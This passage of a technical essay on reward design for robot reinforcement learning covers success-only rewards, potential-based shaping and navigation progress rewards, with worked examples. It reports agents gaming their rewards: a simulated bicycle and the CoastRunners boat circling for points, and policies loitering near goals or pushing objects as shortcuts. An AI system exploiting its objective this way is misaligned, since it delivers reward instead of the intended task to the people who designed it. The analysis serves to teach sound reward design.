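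GridToPix first trains an agent that receives a simplified map or list of positions instead of camera images. This agent is rewarded only for success, and an agent with a camera then learns to imitate it. The first agent reached 94% success in PointGoal with the same kind of reward, so rare success can't fully explain the camera agents' zeros. Jain and colleagues suggest that camera agents fail because they have to learn to see and plan at the same time. Progress rewards can still help when combined with GridToPix. With both, PointGoal SPL was 69 and furniture moving succeeded 62% of the time.

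Easier tasks can also give agents early successes. Savva and colleagues trained one set of agents in the Gibson buildings and another in the larger Matterport3D buildings. The Gibson-trained agents did better even when tested in Matterport3D, where those with depth sensors had an SPL of 0.68, against 0.54 for Matterport3D-trained agents with the same sensors. They attribute this to the shorter Gibson episodes, in which random exploration finds rewards more often. Their reward included progress, so easier tasks can help even when success isn't the only thing rewarded.

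*Hindsight relabelling*, which Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), turns failed attempts into successful examples for other goals. If the robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hallway, the program stores the attempt a second time with the hallway as the goal and a reward for reaching it. Because the policy receives the goal as an input, learning to reach the hallway can help it reach other places, including the kitchen. The method needs a predicate that works for any goal and a learning algorithm that can reuse stored experience, such as TD3. It suits PointGoal well but helps less when failures look nothing like the task. For example, relabelling an attempt that smashed a mug teaches the robot how to smash a mug. Jain and colleagues list hindsight relabelling as an idea that could be combined with GridToPix.

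### Starting from a policy that sometimes succeeds

Vision-language-action models have made success-only rewards far more practical, because a model that has imitated demonstrations often succeeds before reinforcement learning begins. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO to train such a model, OpenVLA-OFT, with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. It discards groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, makes the policy's choices more random during training, raises the upper limit on an action's new probability from 1.2 to 1.28 times its old one, and drops the KL penalty.

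| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, all demonstrations | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| Twelve RoboTwin 2.0 tasks | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Four tasks on physical robots | 17.5% | 38.5% |

In the second row, a policy trained with one demonstration per task and a success-only reward did better than one that had imitated all the demonstrations without reinforcement learning. On LIBERO's long tasks alone, success rose from 17.3% to 91.7%.

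However, the method depends on the demonstrations. Li, Zuo and colleagues tested this on five RoboTwin tasks by varying the number of demonstrations the model had imitated. Reinforcement learning raised average success from 28.2% to 50.4% with 1,000 demonstrations per task, and from 7.3% to 25.4% with 100. With none, success began at 0% and stayed there, as it had for the agents in *GridToPix*.

GRPO's arithmetic explains much of this. The policy learns from a group of attempts only if the group contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight contains both with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸. In a task of picking up two bottles, the model succeeded in 1.2% of attempts after 100 demonstrations and 29.7% after 1,000. Assuming all starting states are equally hard, about 9% of groups would contain both outcomes in the first case and 94% in the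 second. Reinforcement learning raised the success rates to 4.3% and 68.3%.

The same formula implies that training also stalls when the robot almost always succeeds, since only 8% of groups mix successes and failures at a 99% success rate. *PolicyTrim* (2026) addresses this stall and a second problem, that a 0-or-1 reward is the same for quick and slow successes. It adds a reward for using fewer steps, so attempts can earn different rewards even when they all succeed, and a term that keeps training stable. The extra reward gives up some of the simplicity that made success-only rewards hard to hack, since a robot can also save steps by being careless.

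*π∗0.6* (2025) includes speed in the success label. Its reward is −1 on every step before the last, then 0 for a success or a large negative number for a failure. A success after 200 steps totals about −200, and one after 300 steps about −300. The failure penalty has to be large because, if it were only 100, failing after 10 steps would total about −110, which is higher than the total for a success that took 200 steps.

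The choice between sparse and dense rewards can also depend on the model. For a pick-and-place task, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) rewarded the model π0.5 only for the grasp (0.2) and the placement (1), but gave OpenVLA a dense reward.

High success on a benchmark may not carry over to altered tasks. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which OpenVLA and π0 averaged more than 90% success on standard LIBERO but 0% when testers changed the objects' positions or the task. The paper's own system, which uses the coding agent Claude Code with no robot training and no access to the success predicate, reached 87.0% on the altered tasks. SimpleVLA-RL showed some transfer. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained on nine tasks from a LIBERO suite and tested on a tenth each time. Reinforcement learning improved success on all nine held-out tasks, while further imitation often reduced it to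 zero. These tests still used LIBERO's own scenes and predicates, so they provide little evidence about the kinds of changes that made OpenVLA and π0 fail.

### Pushing instead of grasping

In RoboTwin's "move can pot" task, the robot has to put a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasps the can, carries it and sets it down. After reinforcement learning, SimpleVLA-RL's policy pushed the can across the table instead. It did the same in tasks that require placing one object to the left or right of another. Li, Zuo and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut", and present it as the kind of discovery a policy can't make through imitation.

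There is a good case that pushing the can isn't hacking. The can ends up where the task requires it, so the predicate hasn't counted a failure as a success. A push earns the same 1 as a grasp, so the reward didn't favor pushing, and success at the task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%. Other task designers have also accepted pushing. The Max Planck Society's *Details of the Tasks (Phase 3)* notes that the first of four levels of a task in which a robot moves a cuboid "can be solved by pushing". *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) likewise specifies goals and constraints but not the sequence of actions.

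But the demonstrations are evidence of what the designer wanted. People lift a can for reasons that a test of its final position leaves out, such as avoiding spilling it, scratching the table or knocking over whatever is in the way. A policy that has stopped grasping may also get stuck at the edge of a tray. Pushing depends on friction, which simulators only approximate. Neither pushcut task was among the four that Li, Zuo and colleagues tried on physical robots, so their results don't show whether the pushes would work on a real table.

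Pushcut is reward hacking if pushing serves the intended task less well than grasping does. No published result shows this, so on present evidence pushcut is a legitimate solution. The same push could be a hack if the object were an open can of soup, which might spill, even though the reward, the predicate and the motion would be unchanged.

A designer who wants the robot to lift an object can make lifting a condition of success. The second level of the Max Planck task puts the goal 8.25 cm above the ground, so the robot can't get the object there by pushing it. In a jelly-handling task, *LLM4Robot-Bench* requires the robot to lift the jelly, return it and release it without damaging it at any point. Each added condition rules out a shortcut, but the program must then measure one more thing correctly, and the robot is less likely to achieve a first success.

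## Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A robot that gets no reward until its first success needs some guidance, such as a bonus for moving in the right direction. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this on a simulated bicycle that had to stay upright and reach a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. It learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m, because it was rewarded on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and not penalized on the other half. If the goal is far away, a lap with a 20 m radius includes about 40 m of rewarded progress, even though the bicycle ends up where it began.

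Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a bicycle moving along four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, and the step into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step to the right between positions. A bicycle that rides straight from the first position to the goal now totals 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. One that shuttles between two adjacent positions gains 2 moving right and loses 1 moving left, so each round trip adds 1. It can continue forever, and after 107 round trips its total exceeds that of the bicycle that rode to the goal.

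The CoastRunners boat, which circled a lagoon instead of finishing the race, exploited the same fault. According to OpenAI, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The game subtracts nothing when a target reappears, so every lap added to the score, even though the boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way. Dharna and colleagues note that it is reasonable to reward a player for items along a path until the items respawn. They think the boat would probably not have circled forever on a track without the lagoon.

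### The theorem

Adding terms to a reward to make learning faster is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot create such loops. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually higher for states closer to success. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. For a step from state s to state s′, the robot then receives, on top of the original reward,

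F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that the policies with the highest return under the original reward are exactly those with the highest return under the original reward plus F, whatever potential the designer chose.

The proof adds up the extra reward over an episode. For three steps, with each reward discounted as usual, the sum is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

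In the sum of discounted shaping rewards, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. Over N steps, the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero in the state where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the robot started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's average return by the same amount. In an episode that never ends, γᴺ shrinks towards zero and the result is the same, provided that the potential is bounded, a condition that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) specifies.

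Because every policy's return shifts by the same amount, the ranking of all policies, including suboptimal ones, does not change. The shaped reward is therefore unhackable with respect to the original, even under the strict definition of Skalse and colleagues.

### A loop on a grid

Suppose a robot on a floor grid is four squares from its goal. It can loop around a block of four squares, whose distances from the goal are 4, 3, 2 and 3, and return to its starting square. Reaching the goal gives 10, γ is 0.99, and the potential is minus the number of squares to the goal. The table compares the discounted values of a bicycle-style bonus, which gives 1 for each step closer and nothing for a step away, and the potential-based bonus.

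| Route | Goal reward only | With the bicycle-style bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.70 | 13.64 | 13.70 |
| One lap, then to the goal | 9.32 | 15.10 | 13.32 |
| Laps forever | 0 | 50.50 | 4.00 |

The bicycle-style bonus makes endless laps the best policy. The potential-based bonus adds exactly 4 to every row, so the direct route stays best. Without a discount, a lap would earn a bonus of +1 +1 −1 −1 = 0. With the discount, it earns 0.16, but it also delays the 4 points of bonus on the way to the goal by four steps, which reduces their value to 3.84, so the total is still 4.

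### Why other bonuses carry no guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without a discount, where the extra reward must sum to zero around every loop. If the sum around a loop is positive, then in some environments the robot gets more reward by circling it than by doing the task. If the sum is negative, then in some environments the robot should travel the loop, perhaps to patrol, but the extra reward stops it from doing so.

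If the bonuses around every loop sum to zero, any two routes between the same pair of states give the same total bonus. The designer can then pick any state as a reference and define the potential of every other state as the total bonus for getting there from the reference. Each bonus is the difference between two potentials, so any bonus that sums to zero around every loop is potential-based. The same argument works with discounting when γ is included.

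The converse applies to guarantees that hold in every environment. A different bonus can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular building, but the designer has to show this for that building.

### Where the episode ends

The proof requires the potential to be zero in the final state, which designers easily overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two states where an episode can end. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, entering the first gives 990 and entering the second gives 109.9, so the robot learns to go to the state with the lower original reward. Setting the potential to zero at both fixes this. A state where one episode ends can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

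Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode has an awkward side effect when the other potentials are negative. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the table, and dropping the mug ends the episode. Dropping it 6 m away gives a shaping reward of 0 − (−6) = +6 in a single step, while driving 25 cm closer gives only 0.31. Delivering the mug is still a better policy, because it earns the same total shaping reward plus the delivery reward. But a robot that has never made a delivery has never received that extra reward, so it may learn to drop the mug.

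Grześ also sets the potential to zero when a time limit ends an episode. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) leaves it unchanged, which adds γᴺΦ(s_N) to the return of an episode that runs out of time. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 500 steps, a robot that times out 1 m from its goal gets only 0.03 more than one that times out 6 m away. With a limit of 50 steps, which is more typical of a short manipulation skill, the difference is 3. Partial credit for getting close may be welcome, but it then becomes part of the task, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

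Ng and colleagues stated the theorem for policies that see the whole state, whereas robots see camera images. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the sum telescopes along every path, whatever the robot can see, so the ranking of policies with a limited view is also unchanged.

### The same optimum, different learning

The theorem compares finished policies and doesn't guarantee that training will find the best one. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that, for several algorithms that estimate each action's return, adding F has the same effect as starting the estimates at the potential instead of zero. The potential is a first guess that experience eventually overrides. A good guess saves time, but a bad one has to be unlearned, which can slow learning arbitrarily, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026).

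Even a potential equal to the true value of every state may not help an agent learn. Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested such a potential on a 25-by-25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. With this potential, every best action gives a reward of exactly 0 and every other action gives less. An agent whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but agents that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. At 1, every untried action looks better than the ones already tried, so the agent has to try them all. At −1, a poor action looks good as soon as its estimate rises above −1, and the agent repeats it. Adding a suitable constant to the potential corrects the mismatch between the starting estimates and the rewards without changing which states the potential favours. But the constant can't apply to final states, so it distorts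 the reward for the last step.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of potential matters to a robot-like learner. Their agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid divided by a line of wall or lava with one opening, and it sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area in front of it. They trained it with PPO for 3 million steps, ten times per condition, and changed only the reward. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. A third condition used a bonus like the bicycle's, based on the straight-line distance.

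| Extra reward | Final success, lava, wide view | Early episodes ending in lava, wide view | Final success, wall, narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% | 96% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53% | 93% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 29% | 68% |
| Bicycle-style bonus | 0% | 8% | not tested |

None of the 20 runs with the bicycle-style bonus learned either task, and the trained agents looped in nearly every episode. The same distances in potential-based form did not cause these failures, but they didn't speed up learning in the lava task. The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths. In a measured example of the dropped-mug effect, a step into lava halfway to the goal gave about +0.5, while the best step forward gave about +0.12.

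The shortest-path potential did help with lava, probably because the shortest path leads through the opening that agents had trouble finding. Without shaping, the agent had not found the opening in 88% of the episodes that ran out of time. The evidence that this potential sped up learning compared with no shaping is borderline with the wide view (p = 0.0499) but stronger with the narrow one (p = 0.007).

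The last column of the table, for a narrow view and a harmless wall, is harder to explain. Three of the ten shortest-path runs never learned, while the other seven reached at least 94% success. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. This can happen because negative potentials give a small bonus on every step, even when the agent stands still, and the bonus grows with the agent's distance from the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added a constant that turned the bonus into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the bonus can't be the whole cause, and the full cause is unknown.

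### Leaving out the discount

Many designers skip γ and reward plain progress, d − d′, where d is the distance to the goal before the step and d′ the distance after it. The standard navigation reward does this. Moving away now costs as much as moving closer earns, so the bicycle would gain nothing by circling, apart from a small effect of discounting. But plain progress is not quite the theorem's term. With Φ = −d,

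F = −γd′ + d = (d − d′) + (1 − γ)d′

and therefore

d − d′ = F − (1 − γ)d′

A plain progress reward equals the theorem's shaping term minus an implicit penalty that grows with distance from the goal. The penalty arises because discounting with γ = 0.99 makes all remaining progress worth 1% less for each step of delay. At 10 m from the goal, it is 0.1 per step, ten times the explicit penalty of 0.01 per step in Savva and colleagues' reward.

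The charge can reverse a decision. Suppose the robot is carrying the mug and is 10 m from the table, and a person is standing in the doorway. The robot can wait five steps for the person to leave, or push past at once and receive a penalty of 0.5 for one step of collision. Either way, it then drives 25 cm per step and receives 10 on arrival.

| What the robot does | Delivery and collision only | With plain progress | With the potential-based term |
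|---|---|---|---|
| Waits five steps | 6.43 | 14.30 | 16.43 |
| Pushes past | 6.26 | 14.53 | 16.26 |

Under the original reward, waiting is better than pushing past. The plain progress reward makes pushing past better, although the designer added it only to speed up learning. The potential-based term adds 10 to both rows, so waiting is still better.

Plain progress can still be a reasonable choice, because most owners want a robot that hurries, and the full formula can reward moving away when the robot is far from the goal. At 10 m, a robot that backs away by 5 cm gets a potential-based bonus of 10 − 0.99 × 10.05 = +0.05. Positive potentials can instead give a negative reward for small improvements. Müller and Kudenko show that when γ is below 1, no continuous potential gives the right sign for every small movement. A designer who chooses plain progress gets a more consistent signal on each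 step but loses the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, so it is worth comparing the size of the hidden penalty with the other penalties it may outweigh.

Language models that write reward code also tend to leave out the discount. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes generated rewards that omit it and add terms such as penalties for stagnation, and the paper doesn't claim that these rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. It also notes that a one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate but can still change which route is best, while a bonus repeated on every step can favour longer episodes.

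### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential during training. The sum still telescopes if the value subtracted for each state is the same value that was added for it earlier, even if the potential function has since changed. In Bahrpeyma's notation, the term becomes γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s), where k counts the versions of the function. Algorithms that learn from stored steps need care, because a stored step may belong to an earlier version than the one in use.

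This allows a fallible model to supply the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision language model to estimate how close a state is to the goal, and refines the potential throughout training. If the model misjudges a scene, learning may slow down, but the best policy stays the same as long as final states have a potential of zero. If the model supplied the reward itself, its errors would become part of the task and could change the best policy.

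### What the guarantee leaves alone

The theorem guarantees that shaping keeps the original reward's best policy, even if that reward is badly designed. In the CoastRunners loop, for example, a designer could turn the target points into a potential by letting Φ count the targets that are currently down. Hitting a target would then add a point and its reappearance would take the point away, so circling the lagoon would earn nothing. But the target points were the only reward, and without them nothing would reward finishing the race. Müller and Kudenko point out that, in general, the incentive to reach a goal has to come from the original reward, because potential-based shaping cannot create it.

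Shaping also cannot add a missing safety rule. The mug errand's reward ignores spilled coffee, so a designer might try lowering the potential by 5 once coffee has spilled. This reduces the reward by 4.95 when the spill happens. But it also adds 0.05 on each later step and 5 when the episode ends and the potential returns to zero. After discounting, these additions exactly cancel the penalty, so the best policy is as likely to spill coffee as before.

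Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried something similar by lowering the straight-line potential on squares next to lava. Learning was no faster, and 56% of early episodes ended in lava, compared with 53% without the change. To make spilling or burning reduce the robot's total reward, the designer has to change the original reward by adding a penalty that is not cancelled later.

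## Rewarding progress in navigation

Plain progress towards the goal is still the core of common navigation rewards, despite its hidden distance charge. Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, used it to train a PointGoal agent for 2.5 billion steps, 33 times as many as Savva and colleagues. DD-PPO (decentralized distributed PPO) is a way of running PPO on many machines at once, and the training took 64 graphics processors just under three days. The reward for each move is

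(d − d′) − 0.01

where d − d′ is the move's reduction in geodesic distance. At the end of the episode the robot also gets 2.5 × SPL, which is zero unless it has issued the stop within 0.2 m of the goal. Savva and colleagues gave 10 points for any successful arrival, so arriving counts for less here, and its value depends on the length of the route.

### An eight-metre episode

Suppose the robot has to drive 4 m down a corridor to a T-junction, turn right and drive another 4 m. That takes 32 forward moves of 25 cm, nine turns of 10 degrees, and a stop. The table compares this run with three worse attempts, using Savva and colleagues' limit of 500 actions. The last column uses the discount factor of 0.99 that Wijmans and colleagues used.

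| What the robot does | Progress | Step charges | 2.5 × SPL | Total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives directly to the goal and stops | 8.00 | −0.41 | 2.50 | 10.09 | 7.92 |
| Turns left at the junction, drives 4 m, comes back, then reaches the goal and stops | 8.00 | −0.91 | 1.25 | 8.34 | 4.53 |
| Stops one move short of the goal | 7.75 | −0.40 | 0 | 7.35 | 6.10 |
| Drives directly to the goal, then turns on the spot until time runs out | 8.00 | −5.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 5.61 |

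A policy that reaches the goal but never stops keeps 30% of the full reward without discounting and 71% with discounting. The discounted figure is higher because a penalty of 0.01 per step, discounted at 0.99, can never total more than 1 point, however many steps the robot takes. Training uses the discounted total, which is higher for both failures in the table than for the robot that took one wrong turn and then completed the task.

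A robot can still learn to stop under this reward. Once it is at the goal, stopping gives 2.5 points, while turning on the spot for the remaining 459 steps gives −0.99, so an agent that knows exactly where it is can easily learn to prefer stopping. The danger is greater for an agent that is half-trained or unsure of its position, because its training reward can look good while its success rate is zero.

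On the task itself, the best agents trained with this reward failed about one validation episode in 1,000, in buildings they had never seen, and their paths were within 3% of the shortest possible. They reached 90% of their peak performance after 100 million steps, but kept improving until at least 1 billion. This is strong evidence that an exact reward can produce a reliable policy in simulation, but the case was an easy one because the agent had a depth camera, a perfect location sensor and the coordinates of its goal. Wijmans and colleagues described navigation with a colour camera and no location sensor as an open problem.

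### The goal behind the wall

The result also depended on measuring distance along the floor. For example, suppose a robot stands against a long wall between two rooms, its goal is 1 m away on the other side, and the only doorway is 4 m along the wall. The robot has to drive 4 m to the doorway, 1 m through it and 4 m back, a total of 9 m.

With straight-line distance, the robot loses 3.1 points driving to the doorway, because it moves from 1 m to 4.1 m from the goal. The rest of the route earns 4.1 points, but these come later and are discounted more. Allowing for 18 turns, the whole correct route earns −0.23 points of discounted progress, less than the 0 earned by stopping at once beside the wall. The reward for arriving would make the trip worthwhile, but it has no effect until the robot first arrives. With geodesic distance, every forward move on the correct route earns 0.25 points, and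 the discounted progress totals 7.0.

### What later designs kept and changed

*RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) kept the step reward unchanged in a benchmark where the robot visits up to 32 goals in a row, each 4 to 8 m from the last. Reaching a goal gives 1 point, and a collision gives −0.1 and ends the episode, so a collision lowers the total reward mainly by removing the chance to reach the remaining goals. On the step when the robot reaches a goal, the 1 point replaces the progress term. Without this rule, when a new goal appeared 6 m away, the change in distance could count as moving 6 m in the wrong direction, and the robot would lose points for reaching the previous goal.

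Li and colleagues trained a route-following agent with GRPO and removed progress from the reward. Their agent gets a single score for each attempt. If it stops d metres from the goal, it scores exp(−d²/18) when d is less than 3 and 0 otherwise. This gives 1 at the goal, 0.88 at 1.5 m and 0.61 just inside the 3 m limit. The score falls by a quarter of the excess path length, measured as a fraction of the shortest path, so a route twice as long as necessary lowers the score by 0.25.

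Progress then adjusts how much each move counts in training. Suppose the shortest route is 10 m and a move brings the agent 2 m closer to the goal. If the attempt scored above its group's average, the move gets 1.2 times the attempt's advantage. If the attempt scored below average, the move gets 0.8 times the negative advantage, so training discourages it less than the other moves. An agent can't accumulate reward by repeatedly approaching the goal, because approaching it never adds to the score.

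*WNM-3D* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that follows spoken-style route instructions by predicting both its next movements and what its camera will see. The model plans 32 small movements at a time, in four blocks of eight. The main term in the navigation reward is geodesic progress over a block, divided by the length of the reference route for that stretch and multiplied by a weight of 0.70. If the reference route covers 2 m and the robot gets 1 m closer, the term is 0.35. This division makes a short, slow stretch near furniture count as much as a long, open one.

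Huang and colleagues also explicitly penalize stopping too early. The *DD-PPO* reward has no such penalty, but a robot that stops 3 m short loses the remaining 3 points of progress and the final reward, which is enough to deter early stops. Huang and colleagues score short plans against stored maps and expert routes without running the simulator further, so a premature stop forfeits very little later reward. They therefore subtract 0.75 to 1.00 in a separate stopping reward, depending on the distance left, and another 0.25 to 1.00 in the navigation reward. A correct stop, within 1.5 m of the goal, earns only 0.15.

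Training standardises the stopping rewards within groups of four plans, so the size of the penalty for a wrong stop matters only when the plans in a group earn more than two different rewards. If one plan stops wrongly and the other three carry on, for example, the wrong stop gets an advantage of about −1.7 whether the penalty is 0.75 or 0.15. Without standardisation, stopping would be worthwhile only if the robot were at least 83% sure that it had arrived, since 0.83 × 0.15 is about equal to 0.17 × 0.75.

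Reinforcement learning with these rewards raised success from 80.7% to 88.7% in familiar environments and from 49.7% to 53.5% in unfamiliar ones, and it shortened the average path by more than 20% in both. These results compare training with and without the whole reinforcement-learning stage, so they don't isolate the effect of the stopping penalty. The 35-point gap between familiar and unfamiliar environments is the more important result for reliability. Although the training program could read exact distances from the map, the trained robot still failed almost half the time in unfamiliar environments.

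### Being near and getting nearer

A progress reward gives nothing to a robot that stands still. He, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Seeing to Experiencing*, instead reward closeness itself. Their method, S2E, first trains a navigation model on videos and then improves it by reinforcement learning on simulated pavements. On every step, the robot gets

(1 − tanh(d/10)) + (1 − tanh(d/2))

where d is the distance to the goal in metres. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so each bracket is close to 1 at the goal and close to 0 far away. The first bracket guides the robot from a distance, and the second changes quickly over the last few metres. Together they give 0.24 per step at 10 m, 0.55 at 5 m, 1.44 at 1 m and nearly 2 at the goal.

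A robot could therefore make a living by loitering. Suppose it can get r points per step just outside the goal, and arriving gives a bonus B and ends the episode. Arriving now is better than waiting one more step if

B > r + γB, or equivalently B > r / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and r close to 2, the bonus has to exceed 200 to make reaching the goal more rewarding than loitering near it. He et al. set it at 2,000, ten times that threshold. If the bonus were 10, as in Savva et al., loitering would be far more rewarding, because a robot standing 1 m from the goal would earn that much in seven steps.

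The margin depends on γ, which engineers often change for other reasons. Increasing γ to 0.999 to make the robot plan further ahead would raise the threshold to 2,000 and eliminate the margin. Without discounting, the bonus has to exceed r times the number of steps left, so the robot would earn more by loitering than by finishing in any episode with more than 1,000 steps to go. A progress reward avoids this calculation because waiting near the goal earns nothing and usually incurs a small step penalty.

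Huang and colleagues also include a term that rises steeply near the goal, exp(−d/0.75), but they reward only its increase over a block of movements. The robot therefore gets a stronger signal in the last metre or two but no reward for waiting there. This is close to the potential-based form. Rewarding only increases in the tanh terms would remove their loitering problem too.

Anyone copying the S2E reward should also check its small extra term for heading towards the goal. As printed, the formula gives more reward for driving away, which is probably a misprint, since the trained model didn't behave that way. In 25 real scenes with five attempts in each, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 32% to 51% on a wheeled robot and from 34% to 55% on a four-legged one. The full reward also had terms for collisions, staying on the pavement and smooth driving, so we can't tell from these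 gains whether rewarding closeness to the goal works better than rewarding progress towards it.

### When one action covers four metres

A small penalty per step caused trouble when designers changed what counted as a step. In *Waypoint Models for Instruction-guided Navigation in Continuous Environments*, Krantz, Gokaslan and colleagues (2021) trained agents that choose a *waypoint*, a point up to 4 m away, and drive to it in a straight line. The reward combined geodesic progress toward the goal, 2.5 points for stopping within 3 m of it, and a penalty for each decision.

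If the penalty is 0.05 per decision, covering 4 m in a single jump incurs a total penalty of 0.05, while covering it in sixteen moves of 25 cm incurs 0.80. Krantz and colleagues realised that the best policy under this reward would always choose the furthest reachable waypoint towards the goal. This is a bad way to follow instructions, because an agent told to "go into the bedroom" may have to pass several similar doorways and should look into them before choosing one.

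They corrected this by subtracting 0.05 for every 25 cm of the *predicted* waypoint distance, so the penalty for four metres is 0.80 however the agent divides it up. Using the predicted distance also penalises waypoints that the robot can't reach. If a wall is 1 m ahead and the agent picks a point 4 m ahead, it gains 1 point of progress and loses 0.80, whereas picking a point 1 m ahead gains the same progress and loses 0.20.

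After the correction, a weaker bias toward long jumps can remain if the discount applies once per decision, as it usually does. With γ = 0.99, the 2.5 points for success are worth 2.45 after two decisions and 1.81 after 32, so taking fewer, longer jumps still increases the discounted value of the final reward.

After training with the corrected penalty, the best waypoint agent chose points 1.6 m away on average. The average distance fell from 2.3 m in the first quarter of an episode to 0.76 m in the last, which suits instructions that start with "leave the bedroom" and end with "wait between the two chairs." These figures cover only the corrected reward, so they don't show how strong the original bias would have been.

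One reason to keep long waypoints is speed. In the same experiments, agents that always moved 25 cm succeeded 2 to 3 percentage points more often and followed shorter paths than waypoint agents, but they took about four times as many actions. From timings on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, Krantz and colleagues estimated that the best waypoint agent would average 6.9 cm per second and the best short-step agent 2.6. SPL favours the short-step agent because it accounts for path length but not time, which would matter to someone waiting for the robot to fetch a mug.

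### Arriving while facing the wrong way

Distance to a point does not account for the direction the robot faces. This direction matters when the goal is a photograph, as in *VLD* (Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025). In that system, one model estimates how many steps separate the current camera image from the goal photograph, and a separate policy uses the estimate to drive the robot. The estimate is most accurate when the two views overlap, so the policy has less accurate information when the robot faces away from the goal.

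The reward is the reduction in true distance to the goal, minus a penalty at each step, plus a bonus for success. The step penalty is proportional to 1 − v, where v is the fraction of the goal photograph's visible points that also appear in the robot's current view. It falls to zero when the robot looks straight at the photographed scene. To receive the bonus, the robot must be close to the goal and in a place where a good view is available, but it doesn't have to face that view. Only the step penalty therefore encourages the robot to turn toward the scene, and this incentive is weak if the penalty is small.

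The policy trained easily on exact distances, but it needed realistic errors in its input to work with distances estimated from images. Milikic and colleagues trained one policy with generic random noise added to its distance readings and another with noise that imitated the image model's own errors, such as large mistakes when the goal is out of view. In simulated homes from the HM3D collection, the first policy succeeded in 94.4% of episodes and the second in 90.2%. When the image model replaced the simulated readings, their success rates fell to 4.9% and 58.7%. The reward used true distances, so neither its exactness nor the high training scores indicated which policy would fail with the image model.

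### Searching for something out of sight

Progress is hardest to interpret in ObjectGoal navigation because the reward depends on the position of an object, such as a refrigerator, that the robot has not yet found.

In the T-junction example, the refrigerator might be equally likely to be 4 m to the left or 4 m to the right. Under the *DD-PPO* reward, a robot that guesses then gets a discounted total of 7.92 if it guesses correctly and 4.53 if it doesn't, an average of 6.2. If the robot can see down the corridors, it does better to turn left, look, and turn round if the refrigerator isn't there. It then gets 7.92 or 7.06, an average of 7.5. So the reward encourages looking when looking takes only a few steps.

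The distance term becomes a problem when the robot has to drive somewhere to look, for example because the refrigerator is in an alcove. Each wrong side trip of 4 m loses 1.47 points in discounted progress and step penalties, and the 50-step delay reduces the value of all later rewards by about 40%. Each move into the wrong corridor also gets an immediate reward of −0.25, even though the move was sensible. Over many homes, the gains and losses from guessing cancel out, so the distance term adds noise to training without helping the robot learn which way to go.

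The final SPL reward makes the penalty larger, because it compares the robot's route with the shortest path to an object whose position the robot didn't know. Wijmans and colleagues point out that a perfect SPL may be impossible in a new environment, since it leaves no room for exploration. The detour penalty of Li and colleagues is harsher on an agent that rarely succeeds. An agent that stops at the start gets 0, while one gets −0.25 if it searches for 20 m without finding the object when the shortest route is 10 m. Their agent already succeeded in nearly four out of five attempts before reinforcement learning, so it had no incentive to give up.

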